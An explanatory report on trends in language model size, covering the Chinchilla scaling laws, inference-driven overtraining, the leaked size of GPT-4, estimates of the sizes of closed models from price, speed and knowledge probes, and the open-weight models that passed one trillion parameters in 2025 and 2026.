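Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how best to divide a fixed amount of compute (roughly 6 × parameters × tokens) between model size and training text. They trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and analysed the results in three ways.

One method was to train each size of model for four different lengths of time and note which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Another was to fix nine compute budgets and vary the model size within each. The loss then forms a valley, with models that are too small on one side and models trained on too little text on the other. The remaining method fitted a single formula to all the runs:

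loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the losses from limited model size and limited training data.

The three methods gave a best model size proportional to C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46, where C is compute, compared with Kaplan and colleagues' C^0.73. An exponent of one half means that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a developer should use 3.2 times as many of each, whereas Kaplan and colleagues' exponent implies 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the tokens.

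These methods gave a best model size of 40 to 70 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla at the upper end of the range.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
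| Loss from limited size (formula) | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss from limited data (formula) | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |

The part of Gopher's loss due to limited training data was about five times the part due to limited model size, so using fewer parameters and more training tokens brought a large gain. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four. It also beat the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on all but one of the common-sense tests given to both models.

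The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Chinchilla used 17% more compute by the rough formula, though training Gopher on enough extra text to match that would have closed only about a fifth of the gap in loss. Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the optimizer, which helped somewhat, and adjusted the mix of training text. Because more training text is more likely to include some test passages, they gave more weight to MMLU and BIG-bench than to tests of text prediction alone. Gopher and Chinchilla were their only two comparable runs at large scale.

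Hoffmann and colleagues attributed Kaplan and colleagues' very different exponent to the learning rate schedule. The learning rate sets how much each training step adjusts the parameters, and developers lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models. Runs that they measured partway through, before the rate had fallen, looked worse than properly scheduled short runs would have, and this distorted the comparison between model size and data.

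*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) offers a different explanation: Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of their parameter counts. Embeddings make up half of a model with about 10 million other parameters. Their share falls as a small model grows, so the count without them rises faster than the full count. The paper used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to simulate losses for 20 models in Kaplan and colleagues' size range. With embeddings left out of the count, the simulated losses gave an exponent close to 0.73. The simulation included no learning-rate effect, so the schedule may have mattered less than Hoffmann and colleagues thought.

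Later work supports growing parameters and tokens in equal proportion, but not the precision Hoffmann and colleagues claimed. For the formula-based method, they gave an interval only 0.001 wide for the exponent. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes a new fit to data points recovered from their published chart, with an exponent of about 0.50 and an interval about 0.045 wide. The best ratio of tokens to parameters is less settled. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Epoch AI's attempt to replicate the work, cites other researchers' finding that this ratio depends on the quality of the training text.

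### What each law implies for a trend line

In Sevilla and colleagues' data, training compute doubled every 5.6 months from 2010, or grew 4.4-fold (0.64 orders of magnitude) a year. If developers always choose the best model size for their compute, the slope of the parameter trend is 0.64 times the scaling law's exponent for model size against compute.

| Law | Exponent | Slope (OOMs per year) | Parameters, growth per year | Tokens, growth per year | Doubling time for parameters |
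|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.47 | 2.9 times | 1.5 times | 7.7 months |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.32 | 2.1 times | 2.1 times | 11.2 months |

Over four years, parameters would grow 76-fold under the first law and 19-fold under the second. The wider interval for Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent makes little difference, as annual growth stays between 2.0-fold and 2.2-fold. Both laws imply much slower growth than the slope of 0.9 that Villalobos and colleagues fitted to the models of 2018 to 2022.

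Switching from one law to the other also cut the best size at Gopher's compute from 280 billion parameters or more to about 70 billion. Because the best size under the new law grows with the square root of compute, returning to 280 billion takes 16 times as much compute, or nearly two years of growth at 4.4 times a year. A company that adopted the new law in 2022 and followed it exactly would therefore have released smaller models at first, then returned to its old size around 2024.

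The law also implied that very large dense models would not be the best use of training compute for years. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a trillion parameters would be the best size only with 221 times Gopher's compute, and 10 trillion only with about 22,500 times. If training compute grew by a factor of 4.4 a year from Gopher's release in December 2021, it would reach those levels in mid-2025 and late 2028. Jensen Huang had forecast models with more than 100 trillion parameters by 2023.

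### Training past the optimum

Hoffmann and colleagues' calculation minimises the cost of training and ignores the cost of using the model afterwards. Generating or reading one token takes about 2 operations per active parameter. For a dense model, the total over its lifetime is

6 × N × training tokens + 2 × N × tokens served

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, looked for the model that reaches a given loss with the least total compute for training and inference. In their main example, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model trained at Hoffmann and colleagues' optimum, and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model can reach the same loss if it is trained for longer. The table shows the calculation, reconstructed from the saving they reported.

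| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 0.6 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| Operations for training | 4.8 × 10²² | 5.5 × 10²² |
| Operations for serving 2 trillion tokens | 5.2 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²² |
| Total | 10.0 × 10²² | 8.3 × 10²² |

The smaller model takes more compute to train but 17% less overall. It breaks even after serving roughly 600 billion tokens, and its advantage grows with every token after that. When demand is low, the best size changes little. To match the quality of a 7-billion-parameter model and serve 100 billion tokens, Sardana and colleagues recommended 6 billion parameters. To match a 30-billion-parameter model and serve 10 trillion tokens, they recommended 13.6 billion parameters trained on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28% of the total compute.

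These savings may be somewhat overestimated. The 7-billion-parameter model would need about 190 training tokens per parameter, while Hoffmann and colleagues had tested ratios only up to about 100. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 small models at ratios of 10 to 10,000 and found that the loss kept falling as the ratio rose, but more slowly than a formula fitted only to ordinary ratios would predict. The method also requires a developer to estimate demand before training begins.

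Meta's Llama models show how much more data developers began using to train models of the same size. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model with 70 billion parameters, which Meta had trained on about 2 trillion tokens. In April 2024 Meta released Llama 3 70B, which had the same number of parameters but was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The extra data raised training compute 7.5-fold, to 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

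The next table compares the sizes of several models with the best size for their training compute. The best size is Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate of 67 billion parameters at 5.76 × 10²³ operations, scaled in proportion to the square root of compute.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Best size for the compute | Actual size ÷ best size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
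| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 50 billion | 3.5 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Oct 2021 | 530 billion | 0.27 trillion | 0.5 | 82 billion | 6.5 |
| Gopher | Dec 2021 | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.1 | 63 billion | 4.5 |
| Chinchilla | Mar 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 68 billion | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | Jul 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 29 | 81 billion | 0.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Apr 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 75 billion | 0.1 |
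| Llama 3 70B | Apr 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 220 billion | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Jul 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 540 billion | 0.7 |

In its announcement of Llama 3, Meta estimated that training an 8-billion-parameter model on about 200 billion tokens of text would make the best use of training compute. It used 15 trillion tokens, 75 times as many, and reported that both the 8-billion and the 70-billion-parameter models were still improving at that point. Meta acknowledged that larger models could have matched them with less training compute.

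The 405-billion-parameter model is an exception to the shrinking, at nearly six times the size of any earlier Llama model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta chose its size by fitting a scaling law to small training runs on its own data and extrapolating to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. By that law, the model was almost exactly at the optimum, and only the smaller models were trained past it. Meta also found that loss near the optimum becomes less sensitive to model size as compute increases, so a developer can make a large model somewhat smaller than the optimum without losing much quality.

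### The source of GPT-4's 1.8 trillion

Most accounts measure the decline from a peak at GPT-4, released in March 2023, but OpenAI has never disclosed the model's size. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the parameter count, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, the news outlet Semafor reported that same month that GPT-4 had one trillion parameters, based on eight anonymous sources.

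On 20 June 2023 George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said on a podcast that GPT-4 combined eight models of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all. In its notes for the episode, *Commoditizing the Petaflop* (2023), Latent Space calls the discussion of GPT-4 "mostly rumor". According to The Algorithmic Bridge, Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of PyTorch, cautiously backed the claim later that day, saying he "might have heard the same".

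The rounder figure of 1.8 trillion dates from 10 July 2023, when the research firm SemiAnalysis published Patel and Wong's *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023) for its subscribers. The article attributed its information only to "many sources". The details leaked onto Twitter almost at once, and The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) lists them. GPT-4 reportedly had 120 layers and 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, used two experts to process each token, and was trained on about 13 trillion tokens.

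Sixteen experts of 111 billion parameters each make 1.78 trillion, close to Hotz's total, although he had half as many experts. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both accounts may come from the same source. Chintala wrote that people in the field were sharing such information privately. At Nvidia's conference in March 2024, Huang's keynote included a model labelled "GPT-MoE 1.8T". Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) describes how many viewers took this to be GPT-4, but the label didn't name OpenAI's model, and Nvidia could have taken the number from the leak.

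If the leaked figures are right, GPT-4 had ten times as many total parameters as GPT-3 but was much closer to it in active parameters. Its two active experts would have had 222 billion parameters together, plus those in the attention layers, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

Patel and Wong explained the sparse design by the cost of serving. To generate a token, the hardware has to load every active parameter from memory. Keeping up with a fast reader takes about 33 tokens per second. For a dense model with a trillion parameters at 2 bytes each, that means loading 67 terabytes per second. They calculated that a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs could not do this, and put the practical limit for dense models on such a server at around 300 billion parameters. A model is therefore cheaper to serve if it is smaller, or if it uses only some of its parameters for each token.

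### Why the leading models shrank

In April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release, Sam Altman told an audience at MIT that the field was "at the end of the era where it's gonna be these giant models" (Meyer, 2023). He wanted attention to shift from parameter counts to capability, and compared the race for parameters to chipmakers' earlier race for clock speed, but added that parameter counts might still "trend up". VentureBeat raised a GPU shortage as a possible motive, while Aidan Gomez, the head of the rival company Cohere, thought developers had realised that their models were larger than necessary. OpenAI had just stopped publishing its parameter counts, so outsiders could not check Altman's claim against its models.

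In a December 2024 article for Epoch AI, *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) estimated from prices and speeds that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. Growth at the pace from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would have produced a model with about 7.6 trillion parameters by then, 38 times his estimate for GPT-4o. He warned that the GPT-4o figure could be off by a factor of two, and it also depends on the leaked size of GPT-4. Open-weight models are firmer evidence. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3 70B both outperformed the original GPT-4 on benchmarks overall.

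Erdil named the switch from Kaplan's scaling law to Hoffmann's as one cause, and it can reduce model sizes only once. It explains the drop in dense models well, from Gopher's 280 billion parameters to 65 billion for Meta's first LLaMA, but it explains the drop from GPT-4 to GPT-4o poorly. If the leak is accurate, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens and had somewhat more than 222 billion active parameters, so its ratio of tokens to parameters was already over twice Chinchilla's.

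Demand is a better explanation for that drop. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, use of these models probably grew far more than the companies had planned for, and serving became a large part of their costs. Erdil expected demand to grow more slowly after this jump. Sardana and colleagues' cost formula also suggests that the effect is limited. If served tokens and training tokens grow at the same rate, the best model size stays a constant factor below Hoffmann and colleagues' line and rises with the same slope. Demand pushes models further below the line only while served tokens grow faster than training tokens.

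Distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one, made the smaller models good enough to replace the larger ones. The simplest way is to have the large model write training text for the small one. A developer with access to the large model's internals can also train the small model to match its probabilities for each next token. Erdil thought that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably distilled, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had confirmed it. Meta openly did something similar when it used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller Llama models after their main training. Distillation requires large models to learn from, so it shrinks the models that companies sell more than the largest ones they train, which a chart of released models can miss.

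The remaining two causes were still gaining strength at the end of 2024. One was having models generate long reasoning before they answer. If a model produces ten hidden tokens for every token the user sees, the speed and lower cost of a smaller model become much more valuable.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, studied a related use of computation, in which a model makes several independent attempts at a problem. With a fixed budget, a smaller model can make more attempts. The operations for one attempt by a 70-billion-parameter model pay for ten by a model with 7 billion. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

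1 − (1 − p)^k

A small model that solves a problem in 6.7% of its attempts therefore has an even chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, the same chance that a large model with a 50% success rate has in one. Roberts and colleagues found, from fits to 106 models, that the best size under such a budget was far below Hoffmann and colleagues' optimum, and the small, heavily trained models they built to check this did perform better. This supports Erdil's reasoning only in part, because all their models had fewer than a billion parameters and their measure counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right. In practice, benefiting from repeated attempts requires a way to recognise the right one.

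The other cause was synthetic data, which is training text generated by a model. A developer can use a lot of compute to produce each token, for example by having a model work through hard problems and keeping the good solutions. Total compute then rises while the number of parameters and training tokens stays the same, which weakens the usual link between compute and model size.

Erdil doubted that even these continuing causes would keep making models smaller. Very small models have limits, however good their training data, and may lose coherence over long passages or miss the patterns needed for harder problems. When the computing budget for each answer is small, a small model that can reason at length may outperform a large one, but Erdil expected the larger model to gain more as the budget rises. Cheaper and faster hardware raises that budget every year, which pushes the best model size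 back up.

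## Estimating the size of models whose developers publish no count

The leading American laboratories no longer publish parameter counts for their main models, so the missing sizes are mostly those of the most capable and expensive systems. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", because whether a value is missing is related to the value itself. If sizes were missing at random, a trend line fitted to the rest would be less precise but would still have the right slope on average.

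Suppose that the largest closed model (one whose parameters outsiders cannot download) grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year from 2019 to 2026, and that the largest open model is always a fifth of its size. A trend line fitted to the largest closed model of each year through 2022 and the largest open model of each year afterwards has a slope of 0.37 orders of magnitude a year. The estimated doubling time is then 9.8 months instead of 7.2, although neither group has slowed down.

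Outsiders have tried to estimate the parameter counts of closed models from their speed and price, and from tests of how many obscure facts they can reproduce.

### Speed and price

In December 2024, Erdil estimated the sizes of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from their speeds and prices. He could do this because loading a model's active parameters limits how fast it can generate text.

| Model | Tokens per second for each user | Price per million output tokens |
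|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original) | | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | at most about 55 | $30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 100 to 150 | $10 |

He started from GPT-4, at its reported 1.8 trillion parameters, and modelled how fast and cheaply Nvidia's H200 GPUs could serve it and scaled-down versions of it. He assumed that an H200 costs $3 an hour. At GPT-4o's price, a GPU covers this cost by generating 300,000 tokens an hour, or about 83 per second across all its users. If half the price is markup, it needs to generate 167 per second. A company can raise this total by serving more users at once, but each user then gets text more slowly. Price and speed together therefore limit how large the model can be.

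Erdil concluded that a model served comfortably at more than 100 tokens per second, at OpenAI's price and with a plausible markup, would be about an eighth of the size of GPT-4. Taking GPT-4 to have 1.8 trillion parameters, he put the model's size at around 200 billion.

The argument for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was looser. A highly optimised system might have served the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price, but without any profit. Erdil assumed that Anthropic charged a substantial markup, which would make Sonnet considerably smaller than GPT-4. Sonnet's speed also hardly fell with 100,000 tokens of context. From this he guessed that it had about 400 billion parameters.

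His estimate for GPT-4o has a margin of error of a factor of two, giving a range of 100 to 400 billion parameters. He gave no range for Sonnet, so it is uncertain which model is larger.

A factor of two may be too narrow, because the scaled-down versions of GPT-4 presumably keep its ratio of total to active parameters, which is about 8 if the leaked details are right. An eighth of GPT-4 would have about 28 billion active parameters. At DeepSeek-V3's ratio of 18, a model with that many active parameters would have about 500 billion in total. Numerical precision also affects the estimate, because a company that stores each parameter in one byte instead of two halves the data to be loaded and can serve a model with up to twice as many parameters at the same speed.

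### Testing for obscure facts

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, objected that speed and price depend on hardware, software and the number of users served together, none of which is a property of the model. He proposed measuring the facts stored in the parameters instead. A model can calculate a sum, but it has to store the year in which a provincial museum opened. Picking one year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits, and the experiments that Li cites put a model's capacity at roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The number of facts a model has stored therefore sets a minimum for its size.

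Nobody can count all the facts in a model, so this limit doesn't give a size by itself. Li instead wrote a test of 1,400 questions, measured how scores rise with size among open-weight models, and based his estimates on that statistical relationship.

The test has seven tiers of 200 questions. An easy question asks for the capital of Norway, and one of the hardest asks which country contains the mountain Tadekho Hill (Canada). GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions. Most of these are easy, because a language model can't reliably write questions about facts it doesn't know. Another 557 came from the public database Wikidata, and 345 more ask for a computer scientist's research field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work. Six "landmark" models, from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, determined the tiers. Each question went into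 the tier of the smallest landmark that answered it correctly, and questions that none of the six answered correctly went into the seventh.

In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, a correct answer scored 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. Naming a researcher's field without any supporting detail scored 0.5. A model's overall score was the average of its seven tier scores. Li fitted a line to 89 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

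score = 0.132 + 0.147 × log₁₀(N)

where N is the total number of parameters in billions. Turning the formula around gives the size of a model from its score:

N = 10^((score − 0.132) / 0.147)

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.719. Subtracting 0.132 leaves 0.587, and dividing by 0.147 gives 3.993. Ten to that power is about 9,800, so the formula gives 9,800 billion parameters, or 9.8 trillion. Li's published estimate is 9.7 trillion, and the difference comes from rounding.

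Because the score is in the exponent, small changes in it have large effects.

| Score | Estimated parameters |
|---|---|
| 0.669 | 4.5 trillion |
| 0.709 | 8.4 trillion |
| 0.719 | 9.8 trillion |
| 0.729 | 11.5 trillion |
| 0.769 | 21.5 trillion |

A change of one percentage point in a model's score changes the estimate of its size by 17%. A model gains a point by correctly answering 14 questions it would otherwise have refused, or seven it would otherwise have got wrong.

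To test the method, Li left out each open-weight model in turn, fitted the line to the others and predicted the missing model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.59, and 88% of the predictions were within a factor of 3. But the formula put Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, at 18 billion, and Nemotron-70B, Nvidia's further-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B, at about 490 billion. The estimate for Llama 3.1 70B itself was also too high, by a factor of around four, so Nvidia's extra training, which added no parameters, nearly doubled the estimate.

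The method also assumes that newer models don't store facts more efficiently than older ones of the same size. Otherwise, a line fitted to older open models would overestimate the size of newer closed ones. Li checked this with 96 open-weight models released between September 2023 and April 2026 and found no detectable change in score over time at a given size. This stability is the method's main advantage over ordinary benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models of a given size improved by about two percentage points a month, so a high score may only mean that a model is recent.

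For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the scores better than active parameters, with R² of 0.79 against 0.51. Part of that gap arises because the active counts cluster between about 10 and 40 billion, which leaves little variation to explain the scores. The typical error in predicted size was only slightly smaller for total parameters. Still, the test is meant to estimate the total count, whereas generation speed depends more on the active count.

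The two methods disagree about GPT-4o. Li's first version gave it 720 billion parameters, 3.6 times Erdil's estimate, and gave GPT-4 only 666 billion. Erdil put GPT-4o at about an eighth the size of GPT-4. A sparser design could explain much of the disagreement over GPT-4o, but not why Li's figure for GPT-4 is just over a third of the reported 1.8 trillion. Training data might explain that, because models store a rare fact more reliably when it appears more often in their training text, and GPT-4o may have been trained on more text per parameter. Li calls his figures "effective knowledge capacity" for this reason, since his method will overestimate the size of models trained on unusually rich text.

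### The floor under the scores

Two independent researchers then reran Li's code and found that it didn't match the paper. In the paper, a model's score on a tier could be negative, but the code replaced every negative score with zero.

This floor mattered because small models tend to guess when they don't know an answer. A model that gets all 200 questions in a tier wrong should score −1 there, which lowers its overall score by 14 percentage points, but with the floor it loses nothing. The floor therefore raised the scores of small models more than those of large ones and made the fitted line too flat. A lead of ten percentage points means 4.8 times as many parameters on that line, but only 2.3 times as many on the researchers' corrected line, which is almost twice as steep.

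They also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong. These included 86 of the 345 questions about computer scientists, flagged because at least two researchers with 50 or more citations shared the name. A model could lose a point on these by accurately describing a different researcher with the same name.

Removing the floor and the doubtful questions lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion, with a 90% interval of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. The researchers warned against treating 1.5 trillion as a confident estimate and took the size of the change as evidence that the method was unreliable.

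It is unclear whether the corrected fit is better than the original. It describes the open-weight models less well, with R² falling from 0.92 to 0.82, and its 90% interval extends a factor of 5.7 in each direction instead of 3. But it was more accurate for Kimi K2.5, which has about 1.04 trillion parameters and is one of the few open models close to the closed ones in size. The original fit estimated 3.1 trillion parameters for it, and the corrected fit 0.68 trillion. The finding that models of a given size had not improved over time held in all the researchers' checks.

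Li accepted the criticism. He replied that he and his AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days without outside review. He also listed results for different scoring rules and sets of open models, in which the estimate for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He concluded that he could not honestly give a single number and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models.

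### The revised estimates

Li's revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers. A model's score is now the share of questions it answers correctly, averaged over the tiers, which can't be negative, so the floor no longer matters. Li also removed or rewrote ambiguous questions. The new line, fitted to 93 open-weight models, is

score = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(N)

with an R² of 0.910. The median error on omitted models is a factor of 1.48, and the 90% interval is a factor of 3.2 in each direction. GPT-5.5 answers 82.6% of the questions correctly by this measure, which gives 4.7 trillion parameters and a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion.

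The next table compares the estimates, in trillions of parameters, with their 90% intervals in brackets.

| Model | First version | Replication | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 (3.2–28.7) | 1.5 (0.26–8.3) | 4.7 (1.5–15) |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 (0.7–6.4) | | 2.2 (0.7–7) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 (1.4–12) | 1.1 (0.2–6.5) | 0.54 (0.17–1.7) |
| Claude Fable 5 | | | 3.5 (1.1–11) |

The revision halved the estimate for GPT-5.5 but cut the one for Claude Opus 4.7 to less than a seventh. Anthropic's models often decline to answer when they are unsure. Without a penalty for wrong answers, a refusal earns no more than a wrong guess, while a lucky guess earns a full point. GPT-4.1 appears to be four times as large as Opus 4.7 with no penalty, but slightly smaller, at 1.3 trillion parameters against 1.5 trillion, when each wrong answer loses two points. The line fits the open-weight models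 about equally well with or without the penalty, so the data don't establish which of the two is larger.

Li chose to have no penalty because it leaves analysts with nothing to adjust to get the answer they want. That is a reasonable defence against manipulation, but it favours models that guess. He treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds. Refusals can lower an estimate greatly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%, which the revised formula converts to 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters. In the fifth tier, the older model refused 15% of the questions and the newer one 85%. Anthropic may have changed the size as well, but a 22-fold reduction is much less likely than a change in how readily the model answers.

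Letting a model reason before it answers also changes the estimate, even though the parameters stay the same. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 62.1% without reasoning and 70.2% with it, which correspond to estimates of 240 billion and 780 billion parameters.

Li also had few very large open models to calibrate against. The largest in his set has 1.6 trillion parameters, about a third of his estimate for GPT-5.5, and very few have more than a trillion. He advises treating estimates above that size as less certain than the 3.2-fold interval suggests. Fitting the line only to mixture-of-experts models, which the leading closed models probably are, raises the GPT-5.5 estimate from 4.7 to 5.5 trillion parameters.

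Li is less cautious in the description of the released software, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP)*, than in his reply to his critics. He still presents the test there as enough to estimate the effective knowledge capacity of any deployed model.

Many of the errors in these estimates are shared, so they won't cancel out in a trend line. The replication lowered the estimates for GPT-5.5 by a factor of 6.6, Opus 4.7 by 3.6 and GPT-5 by 3.1. A change in the scoring rule can therefore move the whole recent end of a trend line by half an order of magnitude or more, and averaging over more closed models won't remove that shift. Independent errors would do little harm, because a 90% interval of a factor of 3.2 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.31 orders of magnitude, less than half the scatter of the twelve landmark models around their line.

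These estimates leave it unclear whether the leading models have more parameters than GPT-4. In December 2024, Erdil put the probability at 80% that most next-generation models, such as GPT-5, would have more parameters than GPT-4. Li's first version put GPT-5 at 4.1 trillion parameters, more than twice GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion, and the replication put it at 1.3 trillion. The intervals around both estimates include GPT-4's reported size.

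### Musk's figures for Grok

Developers sometimes state a model's size without publishing any documentation, as Elon Musk has repeatedly done for Grok, the family of models from his company xAI. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reports that he told an investment conference in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4. According to BestHub, he gave much smaller figures in April 2026 for the versions between Grok 4 and Grok 5.

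| Model | Musk's figure | Status when he gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 3 trillion | released |
| Grok 4 | 3 trillion | released |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.5 trillion | in beta from 17 April 2026 |
| Grok 4.4 | 1 trillion | planned for early May 2026 |
| Grok 4.5 | 1.5 trillion | planned for three weeks after Grok 4.4 |
| Grok 5 | 6 trillion | in training |

Musk is in a position to know the size of his own company's models, so his statements about released versions are better evidence than rumours about a competitor. Andrew Feldman claimed that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters, about 56 times the number later reported. But Musk was speaking to investors and presenting Grok 5 as the smartest AI in the world by a wide margin, so he had a reason to emphasise a large number.

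Li's first version estimates Grok 3 at 2.1 trillion parameters and Grok 4 at 3.2 trillion, which gives some independent support for the figures for these models. The support is weak, because any size from 1.1 to 6.3 trillion would have fallen within the intervals for both estimates.

The figure for Grok 4.3 is harder to reconcile with the others, since it would mean that a later version of Grok 4 has only a sixth of the original's parameters. xAI may have replaced the large model with a smaller one that was cheaper to run, as OpenAI probably did after GPT-4. The estimates for Grok 4.20 fit this explanation. Li's first version estimated that the model had 542 billion parameters when it reasoned before answering, and the replication estimated 768 billion. But the first version's estimate was only 110 billion when the model answered without reasoning. Musk's figures also may not all refer to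 the same quantity, as neither report specifies whether they are total or active parameters.

The xAI trend therefore rises or falls depending on which version an analyst chooses. Model size falls by a factor of six from Grok 4 to Grok 4.3, and would rise twelvefold from Grok 4.3 to the announced Grok 5.

The figures for Grok 4.4, 4.5 and 5 described plans. xAI has since released a model called Grok 4.5, but the release doesn't confirm the planned 1.5 trillion parameters. Musk had scheduled Grok 5 for early 2026, but it was still in training that April. BestHub describes it as one of seven models, ranging from 1 to 10 trillion parameters, running simultaneously on the company's Colossus 2 supercomputer. Its announced size doesn't belong on a chart of released models until xAI releases it and confirms the count. By contrast, anyone can verify the 314 billion parameters of Grok-1, from 2023,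 because xAI published its weights.

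## 2025 and 2026: open models pass one trillion parameters

Growth resumed after 2024 among open-weight models, whose sizes can be verified. The largest open model had 671 billion parameters in December 2024 and 2.8 trillion in July 2026, excluding Switch-C, a 2021 model whose weights Google has published.

| Model | Developer | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Total ÷ active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
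| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | Dec 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | Jul 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | Apr 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Jul 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral AI | Oct 2026 | 1 trillion | 52 billion | 19 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Nov 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 |
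| Ergo | Amazon | Dec 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 20 |

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) rounds the model's parameter counts to 1 trillion total and 32 billion active. The more exact figures come from the survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), appeared in June, but the model seems to date from April, when Li's calibration data already included an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) also fits that date. It claims that Kimi models had been the largest open models for nine of the previous twelve months, which would mean that K2 lost the lead in about April.

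Moonshot AI published K3's weights on 27 July, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. K3's active parameter count comes from the technical report, also titled *Kimi K3* (2026). Mistral Large 4 had 49 billion active parameters at the preview, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). The version Mistral released three weeks later had 52 billion, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). The difference is too small to affect a trend line.

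K3 still held the record in December. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, has the same total and active parameter counts, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, but costs a third less to use. Amazon's Ergo is well below the record. Shivam (2026), in *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*, describes it as the company's first open-weight model of its own.

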